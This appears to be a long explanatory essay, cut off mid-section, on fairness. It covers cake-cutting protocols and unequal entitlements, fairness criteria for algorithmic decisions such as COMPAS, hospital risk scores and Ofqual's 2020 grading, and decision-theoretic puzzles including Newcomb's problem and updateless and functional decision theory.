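1. The mediator picks a person, a knife, a part of the cake and a target proportion.
2. The person moves the knife across that part and cuts as soon as the piece behind it reaches the target proportion of the part's value.
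3. Everyone reports how much they value the original part and the new piece.
4. The mediator either asks another query or announces a division.

Cut-and-choose takes one query of this kind. The mediator gives Maya the whole cake and a target of 1/2, and she cuts at one-third. Maya values the left-hand piece at 1/2 and Leo values it at 1/6, so the mediator can work out that Leo should have the right-hand piece.

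These are declared queries because the protocol explicitly requires Maya's opinion. She is the authority on her own tastes, so nobody else has to guess them. The proof covers all tastes the model allows, so it doesn't depend on a judgement about which are reasonable.

Cut-and-choose requires honest answers, which Brandl and Mackenzie assume so that they can study the number of questions separately from people's incentives. If Maya knew Leo's tastes, she could cut just before the two-thirds mark. Leo would still take the right-hand piece, now worth barely more than 1/2 to him, and Maya would keep one worth almost 5/6 to her. Cut-and-choose also doesn't specify who cuts. If Leo cut honestly, he would get 1/2 and Maya 5/6, so the two might toss a coin for the right to choose.

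With three people, the mediator can ask each person to mark the point where the cake to its left is worth a third of the whole. Whoever makes the leftmost mark gets everything up to it. The other two value the rest at two-thirds or more and share it in the same way. This is proportional, but the first person to receive a piece may envy one of the others, because she has no say in how they divide the rest.

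An envy-free method for any number of people took much longer to find. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found one in 1995 that always finishes, but depending on people's tastes, there is no limit on how many steps it can take. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found one with a fixed limit in 2016. Cut-and-choose needs only one cut to divide a good between two people, whereas Procaccia notes that the limit for Aziz and Mackenzie's method with two people is so large that even its number of digits has almost 20,000 digits.

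### What stays outside the proof

The mediator begins with a list of claimants and what each is entitled to. Brandl and Mackenzie take both as given, and call a division e-proportional if each person i values their own piece at no less than their entitlement, e_i. The mathematics is equally sound whether every entitlement is 1/3, as Yancy asked, or Zaire's is 1/2 and the others' are 1/4, as Zaire asked.

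One way to handle unequal entitlements uses the same trick as Dynamically Linked's. The mediator replaces Zaire with two clones, each entitled to a quarter, divides the pie among four, and gives Zaire both clones' pieces. Here Zaire's entitlement to half determines how many clones he gets, whereas in the commenter's version he gains the half by splitting himself.

Brandl and Mackenzie's main result concerns entitlements that are irrational numbers, which no fraction can express. They imagine a will that divides some land between a child and a grandchild. The child's share x must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's, so

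x = (1 − x) / x.

This gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. The mediator could ask the child to cut a piece worth exactly that much. If the grandchild values the rest at 38.2% or more, the division is done. If not, they can't swap pieces, because the child would be left with one worth only 38.2%. The mediator then has to ask more questions.

Other mathematicians had already found protocols that always finish in such cases. Brandl and Mackenzie prove that no such protocol can guarantee a limit on the number of queries. Whatever limit the mediator sets in advance, some pair of preferences will require more queries, even with honest answers. These protocols still meet Knuth's requirement that an algorithm stop after finitely many steps. By contrast, a mediator can guarantee a limit, though an enormous one, for an envy-free division among a million people with equal entitlements.

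A family solicitor would probably round the child's share to 61.8%, or 309/500. A mediator can then finish within 18 queries, according to a formula that Brandl and Mackenzie cite from earlier work. On land worth £1 million, the child's guaranteed share would fall by about £34. Most people would think this sensible, but it changes the terms of the will, so somebody other than the mediator has to approve it. The theorem also doesn't address the larger question of why the grandchild should get less than the child.

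### Choosing between the criteria

Maya and Leo could also cut along the line between the chocolate and the lemon. Each would then have a piece worth 3/4 to them, so the division would be proportional, envy-free and equitable. Maya would prefer this to the 1/2 she gets as the cutter, while Leo would get slightly less than his earlier 5/6. Both divisions are proportional and envy-free, so those two criteria don't distinguish between them.

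Equitability can, but it requires comparing one person's valuation with another's, which the other two avoid. Maya's 3/4 and Leo's 3/4 are each a fraction of what the whole cake is worth to that person. If Leo hasn't eaten since yesterday and Maya has just had lunch, equal fractions may be very unequal benefits. The mediator has to decide whether that matters, which is a version of the question Zaire's hunger raised.

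*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) argues that research on how people judge such divisions has largely neglected the choice between criteria. In one bargaining experiment Hosseini reviews, people mainly wanted equal outcomes, and cared about envy only once outcomes were equal and efficient. Another study found that participants considered envy-free ways of dividing a good fairer than merely proportional ones. These findings are compatible because the second study compared envy-freeness with proportionality, which is a weaker guarantee, and not with equality. Hosseini also suspects that people judge differently when they have a stake in the result.

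How people reach a division may also matter. In an example from Hosseini, three people divide four indivisible items, and each person values the whole set at 30. They take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, and end up with items worth 16, 8 and 11 to them respectively. The second person gets less than a third of the value and envies the first, although the envy would disappear if a single item were removed from the first person's bundle. Hosseini suggests that people may still find this fair because they took turns, even though a more efficient division exists.

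The turn-taking rule also has a small gap, since it doesn't specify which item to pick when someone has two favourites. The first person values two items at 10 each and picks one. Picking the other would have left the second person an item worth 9 instead of 8, without making anyone else worse off.

Hosseini reports that people find allocations fairer when they have some control over them, so a mediator might sensibly let the claimants choose the criterion. But if Maya wants an equitable division and Leo prefers cut-and-choose with himself as the chooser, the mediator will need a rule for combining their answers, the same step where Xannon got stuck.

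## Fairness criteria in automated decisions

A mediator dividing a cake can ask people how much they value each slice. A bank with ten thousand loan applications learns little by asking applicants what they want, because nearly all of them want the same thing. It needs another standard, and the usual starting point is to treat like cases alike.

### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that this principle has no content of its own. No two people are alike in every respect, so the principle would apply to nobody if "like" meant exactly alike. But any two people are alike in some respect, such as having a surname, so if one similarity were enough, the bank would have to treat everyone the same. "Like" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and identifying those respects requires a rule about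 who should get what. Once the bank has such a rule, it only needs to follow the rule. If everyone who earns over £30,000 qualifies for a loan, two applicants on £35,000 both qualify because of their incomes, and saying that they are alike adds nothing.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that this proves only that the principle is insufficient by itself. He thought it was also necessary, because no other concept expresses the idea that differences in treatment matter. The housing office's undefined need(x) shows how he could be right. Suppose the clerk gives one man a 4 and another a 9, and nobody can find any difference between their circumstances. The clerk has broken no rule, but the man with the 4 still has a good complaint, and the clerk must either find a relevant difference or change a score. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and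 Morals*, answered his critics that equality is empty by its very meaning. He might say that the man is relying on an unwritten rule that clerks must follow their own precedents, but that rule looks very much like the principle Westen wanted to abandon.

Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, applied Westen's argument to rules. The US constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Whether this protects someone who hangs the state governor in effigy depends on whether the act is more like criticising him in public or more like attacking him, and the rule's wording doesn't settle that. Burton argued that if equality is empty because it can't be applied without outside help, then rules are empty too, and lawyers would have nothing left to argue with. Burton concluded that Westen's test was too strict. This is a fair defence of equality, but it doesn't help the bank, because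 Burton and Westen agree that somebody has to decide which similarities count.

### A distance between applicants

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), gave that decision a place in the mathematics. Their criterion, usually called individual fairness, is that for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

- M is the decision procedure, and M(x) is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes for x, such as a 90% chance of a loan and a 10% chance of a refusal.
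- D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no outcome in common. When the only outcomes are a loan and a refusal, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a loan.
- d is the similarity metric, which measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision, again from 0 to 1.

Two applicants' chances may therefore differ by no more than the applicants themselves do.

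Suppose the bank gives Tom a 90% chance of a loan and Rosa a 30% chance, so D is 0.6. Tom has had a job for all of the past ten years. Rosa has had one for three, because she spent the other seven looking after her children. Rosa has paid 95% of her bills on time, and Tom has paid 90%.

If d is the difference in the share of the past ten years that each spent in work, then d = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The gap in their chances is 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so the bank has treated them fairly. If d is the difference in the share of bills paid on time, then d = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the gap is twelve times as large as the criterion allows. Both measures are mathematically acceptable because the distance is never negative, is the same in either direction, and is never made shorter by going through a third person. d is an input to the theory, much as people's entitlements are an input to the mathematics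 of cake-cutting.

The "≤" sign limits how differently two people may be treated but does not require any difference. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, describe the condition as making the distance between outcomes equivalent to the distance between people, which is too strong. A bank that refuses everyone has a D of 0 for every pair, so it satisfies the condition whatever d is. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the procedure serve the bank's aims as well as it can within the limit.

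The ceiling rules out a sharp cut-off. If the bank approves everyone who scores 600 or more and refuses everyone else, D is 1 between an applicant who scores 599 and one who scores 600, although the two may be almost identical. To satisfy the condition, the bank would have to raise the chance of a loan gradually with the score and draw lots for applicants in the middle, which many applicants would probably find stranger than the cut-off.

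Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it. If d is published, Rosa can read this frozen choice and object to it.

### Asking a person for the distances

Ten thousand applicants make about fifty million pairs, so no regulator could consider each pair separately. Computer scientists have tried to work out d from a limited number of human answers.

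*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter may struggle to say whether the distance between two applicants, Rosa and Tom, is 0.3 or 0.4, but find it easier to say whether Rosa is more like Tom or a third applicant, Una. The method therefore uses many such comparisons and few numerical estimates.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung and colleagues (2019) ask people only whether a procedure should treat two individuals alike. They tried this with 43 undergraduates, using records from a data set on reoffending. The students saw details such as each person's age, race, sex, number of earlier convictions and current charge, but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers gave them no guidance about what fairness meant. For every pair that a student said should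 be treated alike, the program's predictions could differ by at most a chosen amount, γ.

The value of γ limits how much predictions can differ even between people who were never compared directly. If a student pairs Ann with Ben and Ben with Cal, and γ is 0.1, the predictions for Ann and Cal can differ by up to 0.2. If γ is 0, all three must get the same prediction, as must everyone in a longer chain of small resemblances.

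These are declared queries, so a person still has to judge who is similar. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes Ilvento's approach as learning from consistent humans, and Jung and colleagues' as relying on an oracle that detects unfairness. "Oracle" suits the mathematics, but it makes the judgement of an undergraduate who has had no instructions sound more reliable than it is.

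Will Fleisher's *What's Fair About Individual Fairness?* (2021) makes four objections to defining fairness as treating similar people similarly. First, a procedure can meet this criterion and still treat everyone badly. Second, methods that learn the measure of similarity from people may also learn their implicit biases, which even an arbiter with no explicit biases may have. Third, applying the criterion requires prior moral judgements, so it cannot be their source. Fourth, the relevant values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can weigh them against each other, in which case no single number could express how similar two people are.

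The third objection is essentially Westen's, and it seems decisive against individual fairness as a definition, though not as a way of checking that a bank applies its own standard consistently. The fourth may go too far, because people often have to choose between values that they can't put on one scale, but it does describe a real difficulty. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) studied how groups would assess fairness on Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Every group agreed on three separate indicators of fairness, but they found it harder to reach an overall assessment, because nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One participant suggested starting with a weight for each indicator and then adjusting the weights.

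### Error rates that cannot all be equal

Public arguments about automated decisions are more often about groups than about pairs of people. The best-known argument concerns COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. The program's defenders answered that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides. It could mean that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

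Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two are hard to combine. Four quantities describe how a program performs for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

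The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words the last of these as a share of everyone flagged, but that would simply be 1 − PPV. Chouldechova's identity needs the share of people who don't reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

The base rate, PPV and FNR together determine the false positive rate. In a group of 800 people with a base rate of 0.5, 400 reoffend. If the FNR is 0.3, the program flags 70% of them, or 280. If the PPV is 0.8, those 280 are 80% of everyone flagged, so the program flags 350 people in all, 70 of them wrongly. The other 400 people don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 70/400, or 17.5%.

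Another group of 800 people has a base rate of 0.25 and the same PPV and FNR. The program flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 35 of the 600 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 5.8%. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to be flagged in the higher-rate group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each.

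A perfect program would escape the problem, since it would never flag anyone by mistake. Otherwise, the designer has to let at least one of the rates differ:

| Rates kept equal | Group with base rate 0.5 | Group with base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (80%) and FNR (30%) | FPR 17.5% | FPR 5.8% |
| FPR (17.5%) and FNR (30%) | PPV 80% | PPV 57% |
| FPR (5.8%) and PPV (80%) | FNR 77% | FNR 30% |

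In the second row, a flag is much weaker evidence of reoffending for members of the lower-rate group, and the program flags many more of that group's members who would not reoffend. In the third, the program misses over three-quarters of the reoffenders in the higher-rate group. The identity proves that the designer has to give something up, but it doesn't determine which of these results is worst.

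Philosophers disagree about which criterion fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brian Hedden's view that a score must be equally good evidence for every group, because otherwise the program treats people differently for belonging to one. Lily Hu objects that an imperfect program can't achieve this for every group a person belongs to. For example, a score might be equally reliable for Black and white defendants but less reliable for young women than for old men. Someone therefore has to choose the groups as well as the criterion. Deborah Hellman thinks a difference in the balance of errors suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it, because differing base rates also affect the balance.

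The consequences of being flagged also matter, because the same error rates could lead to opposite complaints. If the court jails the people who are flagged, a false positive is a serious wrong. If it offers them housing and drug treatment, someone flagged by mistake may benefit, and people may worry more about the reoffenders whom the program missed.

### Choosing what to predict

Using any of these rates assumes that the program is predicting the right thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as specially assigned nurses. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year, and the hospitals treated a high score as a sign of great need.

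The researchers used medical records from a large teaching hospital to compare the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with how ill they were. The program automatically put anyone above the 97th percentile forward for extra care. Black patients at that percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8.

The program predicted costs about equally well for both races. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

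The researchers also trained new versions of the program on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target was fixed in the program, and it became a hidden judgement when hospitals used predicted spending as a measure of need. Checking only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate for both races would have revealed little wrong.

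Measuring need by the number of chronic conditions is a judgement too. A patient with mild asthma and hay fever gets a higher count than one whose only condition is kidney failure. The count is probably much closer than cost to what the hospitals meant by need, but no data set could show that it was exactly right.

### Three public systems

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) audits the values its designers built into it. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Officials and judges decide on removals, so the tool is partly predicting the county's own actions, which are not the same as mistreatment. It then converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20 and gives the household the highest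 score among its children. The highest scores can trigger an investigation automatically unless a supervisor intervenes.

Taking the highest score among a family's children affects large families most. If one child in ten had a score that triggered an investigation, and siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with one child would have a 10% chance of being investigated, while a family with four would have a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Siblings' scores are related in practice, so the real gap would be smaller, but in the same direction. The county might have good reasons for the rule, since one child in danger is enough to justify a visit. The auditors objected that choices like this are policy, but families had to live with them as if they were statistics. They also criticised the use of records that parents cannot change, such as having once been in jail.

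England's 2020 A-level grades depended more openly on human judgement. The pandemic had cancelled the exams that determine university places, so the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for each student and to rank all their students in each subject, with no ties. For large groups, the formula did not use the teachers' grades. It set the number of each grade from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, then assigned the grades by rank. If a group of twenty received two A grades, the teacher's decision about which student ranked second and which ranked third determined who got an A and who got a B.

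When five or fewer students at a school took a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades directly, and for slightly larger groups it combined them with the statistics. A student's grade could therefore depend on how many others had taken the subject. Because teachers tended to grade generously, the rule favoured private schools, which had more small classes. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) reports that grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor areas. Some students went from an A* to a C and lost their university places. The government withdrew the grades within days and allowed students to use their teachers' grades instead.

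Stinson thinks the worst problem was the weight given to each school's past results, because a student at a school that had never had an A* could not get one, whatever the student had done. Stinson considers it reasonable to adjust for how a school's teachers usually grade, and doesn't blame the data or the general decision to predict exam results, but objects to using a school's history in so much detail to grade individuals. Ofqual wanted national results to resemble those of earlier years, and the formula achieved this reasonably well, but students thought their grades should reflect their own work.

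Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid bias in Smart Check, a program for picking out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. In early tests, the program still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap had largely disappeared. But when the city tried the program on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

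Because the developers had written down a measurable definition of bias, they could tell that the correction had failed. But a council representing welfare recipients had objected to the whole project, and reweighting could not address that objection.

### Does similarity need human deliberation?

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that an algorithm on its own can't even treat like cases alike in an unjust society. In one of their examples, a mortgage lender accurately predicts who will repay and treats everyone with the same credit risk the same way. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple live in an area where lenders once refused loans because of the residents' race, and which still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway. A fourth applicant has had no such disadvantages but presents the same risk. Zimmermann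 and Lee-Stronach think the reasons for the first three applicants' risk make their cases morally different from the fourth's, so the lender wrongs them by treating all four alike.

Hiding race and gender from the program doesn't solve this, because other information can reveal them. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can indicate race, since the areas that lenders once avoided have more heat-absorbing pavement and fewer trees. Hiding race and gender also makes it harder to see how much past injustice affects the results. Adding up the separate disadvantages of race and gender isn't enough either, because a Black woman may face obstacles that are not the sum of those facing white women and Black men.

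Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that people must deliberate about which cases are alike, and keep deliberating after the program has run. For example, a loan officer shouldn't decide how to treat an applicant based only on the program's high risk rating. She should consider whether a refusal would hurt this applicant more than it would hurt another, whether different terms would work better, and whether she knows enough to decide yet. If she is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged him in a relevant way, he should get a more lenient rate.

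Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach seem right that deciding which differences matter takes moral judgement, and Rosa's two distances from Tom illustrate why. It is less clear that a loan officer has to make this judgement case by case. The bank could deliberate beforehand and decide, for example, to ignore gaps in employment that were due to childcare. That would be a crude, frozen choice, but Rosa would know about it. Under the officer's discretion, "more lenient" could mean a quarter of a percentage point or two points, depending on which officer Rosa saw. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach acknowledge that many formal methods could be amended to represent similarity less superficially.

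Human discretion can also be applied unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Alex Albright on judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores. They were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Those judges may not have deliberated as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want, but a bank that relies on its officers' judgement can't assume that its officers will either.

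### The case against exact definitions

Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) he objects to the search for precise criteria altogether. He thinks fairness belongs to the whole system of officials, rules and software that makes a decision, so looking for it in the software's statistics alone is a category error.

Even if COMPAS had had equal error rates for every group, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested one program that assessed applicants by video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Such a program could satisfy many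 fairness criteria and still be a humiliating way to choose call-centre staff.

Narayanan also doubts that people can state their values before they have seen the options. He relies on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators discover how much they value one thing over another by choosing between actual policies. An official may not be able to say how many wrongly refused claims would be worth one fraud prevented until she has seen what each policy would do. If so, someone has to invent that number for any formula that requires it in advance. Often the engineers do this, and Narayanan thinks they have no authority to.

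Even a well-argued numerical standard of fairness may not settle a political dispute. In 2016, journalists found that white residents in Amazon's delivery areas were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where the company offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan points out that scholars could produce a definition of fairness to justify almost any level of disparity, and thinks the public should decide how much Amazon must do to make up for the country's history.

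This is a strong argument against treating any formula as the definition of fairness, but a weaker one against writing criteria down. Narayanan himself says that traditional offices mix their values into their policies without stating them, whereas an algorithmic office has to make them explicit. He wants a process that states a system's goals in a form the public can read, and accepts that officials may have to revise those goals as they see what the system does.

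An explicit criterion gives people something specific to challenge. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the hospital program because it predicted a named quantity that they could replace with another. Researchers can also rerun a written procedure with different reasonable choices to see which ones change the result, which is called multiverse analysis. If a caseworker had turned the same patients away because they didn't seem ill enough, there would have been no target variable to replace, and each patient would have had to argue their own case.

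People can only dispute a criterion if they know about it. Narayanan describes how computer programs now influence who receives a donated organ. There are many reasonable views about who should come first, including that some patients deserve an organ more than others. The programs prioritize getting the most benefit from each organ, and he thinks this major change in medical ethics happened with very little public debate.

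## What a person supplies in decision theory

A program that gives each donated organ to the patient who would gain most has to estimate what would happen to every patient with the organ and without it. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, the general rule for such cases is to take the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A spreadsheet can calculate these averages and pick the highest, but only after someone has entered the value and probability of each outcome.

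### Six inputs

The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) · u(o(a, s)),

added up over every state s. To compute it, someone needs:

- the acts to choose between;
- the states, meaning the circumstances that, together with the act, settle what happens;
- the outcome o(a, s) of each act in each state;
- the utility u of each outcome, a number for how much the chooser values it;
- the probability of each state;
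- an account of how the states depend on the acts, which is why P has a small a attached to it.

Leonard Savage, who gave much of this theory its modern form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), used the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and isn't sure whether the sixth is good. The numbers in brackets are utilities the cook might have.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
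|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette (0) |
| **Break it into a saucer first** | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| **Throw it away** | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (6) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If the cook thinks the egg is 90% likely to be good, the bowl scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, slightly more than the saucer's 8.8. At 80%, the bowl scores 8 and the saucer 8.6. Her choice doesn't affect whether the egg is good, so she can use the same probabilities in every row. The utilities come from her, and asking her for them is a declared query, although economists often try to infer utilities from people's behaviour instead.

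The table leaves out nearly everything about the cook's life. Suppose a neighbour would lend her more eggs, so that spoiling the bowl is worth 5 to her instead of 0. At 80%, the bowl then scores 9 and beats the saucer. Savage called a simplified description like this table a small world. In principle, the cook should make a single choice between complete plans for her life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this was ridiculous as practical advice, so he allowed people to isolate smaller problems and solve those. But he admitted he had no rule for isolating them, and suspected that doing so was a matter of judgement and experience.

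### Protection in a car park

An example from the philosopher James Joyce shows how badly the choice of states can go wrong. A driver who is late for a meeting parks in a rough area, and a man offers to protect her car for $10. She has heard that drivers who refuse come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace, while those who pay find their cars intact.

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
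|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$410 | −$10 |
| **Refuse** | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing leaves her $10 better off in both columns. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, and under the principle of dominance, people should reject the dominated act without considering the probabilities. Following the principle here means refusing to pay, which is a bad choice because paying keeps the windscreen intact.

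She can fix this by choosing states that her act doesn't affect, such as what the man is disposed to do:

| | Smashes it only if she refuses | Smashes it anyway | Leaves it alone anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$10 | −$410 | −$10 |
| **Refuse** | −$400 | −$400 | $0 |

Paying is now $390 better in the first column and $10 worse in the others, so she should pay if she thinks the first column is more than 2.5% likely. She could instead keep the original table and use different probabilities in each row. If refusing makes a smashed windscreen certain and paying makes it impossible, the expected cost is $400 for refusing and $10 for paying. Either way, she has to know how protection rackets work. She also has to decide which possibilities to ignore, such as a man who only smashes the windscreens of people who pay him.

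### Newcomb's problem

In the car park, the driver's act affects the man's behaviour. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is harder because the act is strong evidence about the state but doesn't cause it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor who was right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they expected the player to take just that box.

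In evidential decision theory (EDT), Pₐ(s) is P(s | a), the probability of the state given that she chooses the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, then:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000;
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She should therefore take one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. A causal theorist can represent the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables respond when another is changed. The graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, since the prediction came first. To evaluate an act, the theorist cuts any arrows leading into it, sets its value by hand, and follows the remaining arrows forward. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out this procedure, known as an intervention, and wrote it do(a). Setting the act leaves the prediction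 alone, so the million has the same probability p of being there in both cases:

- one box: p × $1,000,000;
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better at every value of p. Both theorists choose the larger of two numbers, and they agree about the money, the boxes and the predictor's record. They disagree about whether a person making a choice should consider what that choice is evidence for. Each theorist's answer is a normative assumption that the arithmetic cannot test.

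Even the evidential answer depends on how the player interprets the 99%. Suppose 990 of 1,000 earlier players took one box, and the predictor guessed "one box" every time. The predictor was right in 99% of cases, but the ten people who took both boxes all found the million. An evidential theorist would then take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, an evidential theorist would take one box whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%.

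MacDermott and colleagues explain how players could learn the probabilities from data. An evidential theorist could watch similar people play. A causal theorist could run an experiment that assigns choices at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Both would need players similar enough to themselves, and would have to decide which similarities count, much as the bank did with its applicants.

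Theorists commonly claim that their theory gets Newcomb's problem right. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that they rarely define what getting it right means. He proposes to imagine a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and to compare the average winnings. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two boxes if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Assuming that EDT would lead people to take one box, CDT does better if

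Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

A predictor who can tell from people's body language how they reason might have a Δ close to 1, and EDT would then do far better. A predictor who looks only at age and sex would make the same predictions whatever theory people had been taught, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would win by $1,000 per person. Both predictors could have been right 99% of the time before the policy began. The standard description of the problem therefore doesn't determine which theory wins, even if both sides accept this measure. A causal theorist might also reject the measure, because a player facing the boxes is not deciding which theory people should be taught.

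Sjölander found another unstated choice in the usual formulas, which average utility over a population rather than use each person's own. Suppose 70% of people would be happier smoking and 30% would be happier not smoking, even after counting the risk of cancer. If happiness scores 1 and unhappiness 0, everyone who maximises the population average will smoke, and the average will be 0.7. If everyone knew and maximised their own utility instead, the average would be 1. He suspects that some authors meant the individual version but wrote down the population one.

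### Wei Dai's black box

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which treats the agent as a program that may run in several places at once. For example, a predictor who simulates the agent runs a second copy of it. For each possible output, the agent predicts what would happen in all of these places if the program returned it, then returns the output with the best results. Dai left these predictions to a component he called "mathematical intuition", which he treated as a black box.

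Dai and Yudkowsky discussed what this component had to do, using a puzzle from Gary Drescher. An agent can choose one of seven actions, A1 to A7, and action A_i is worth i, so the agent should choose A7. But suppose the agent knows that it always maximises utility and that A7 is worth 7. If it supposes that it will choose A6, it can infer that A6 must be worth at least 7, although A6 is worth 6 by definition.

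Dai answered that his agent would never reason like this. To evaluate A6, it would replace its own program with the instruction "return A6", run the rest of the world, and get 6. He then added that his answer assumed the black box evaluated actions this way.

Yudkowsky thought that the agent needed causal graphs to tell it which conclusions to avoid. In his example, someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy will conclude that somebody else did, but someone who asks what would have happened if Oswald hadn't fired will normally conclude that Kennedy would have lived. The agent has to treat "I choose A6" in the second way, as a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if something were different.

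Dai could not see what causal graphs added and asked for a problem that his theory couldn't solve without them. One respondent divided his "mathematical intuition" into two parts. The first updates a causal graph when the agent's output changes, and Pearl had explained how to do this. The second invents the graph, and so decides what depends on what. Nobody had specified how to do that, and the respondent wrote that "this part is still magic".

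After reading some of Pearl's work, Dai still disagreed about what the agent should assume when predicting the results of A6. He wanted it to suppose that A6 had the higher expected utility, because a similar agent facing the same choice would then choose A6 too. He thought this would do no harm, because the agent would drop the assumption before calculating the utility. Someone asked why the agent would bother to calculate if it already "knew" that A6 was best. Dai suggested that the questioner was anthropomorphising the procedure, since none of its steps involved asking that question. This was true of the steps he had written, but the disputed inferences took place inside a step he had not written out.

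### If a computation had a different result

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) made the role of the computation explicit. In CDT, the theorist intervenes on a physical fact, how the agent's body behaves, whereas in functional decision theory (FDT) she intervenes on a logical fact, the output of the agent's decision function.

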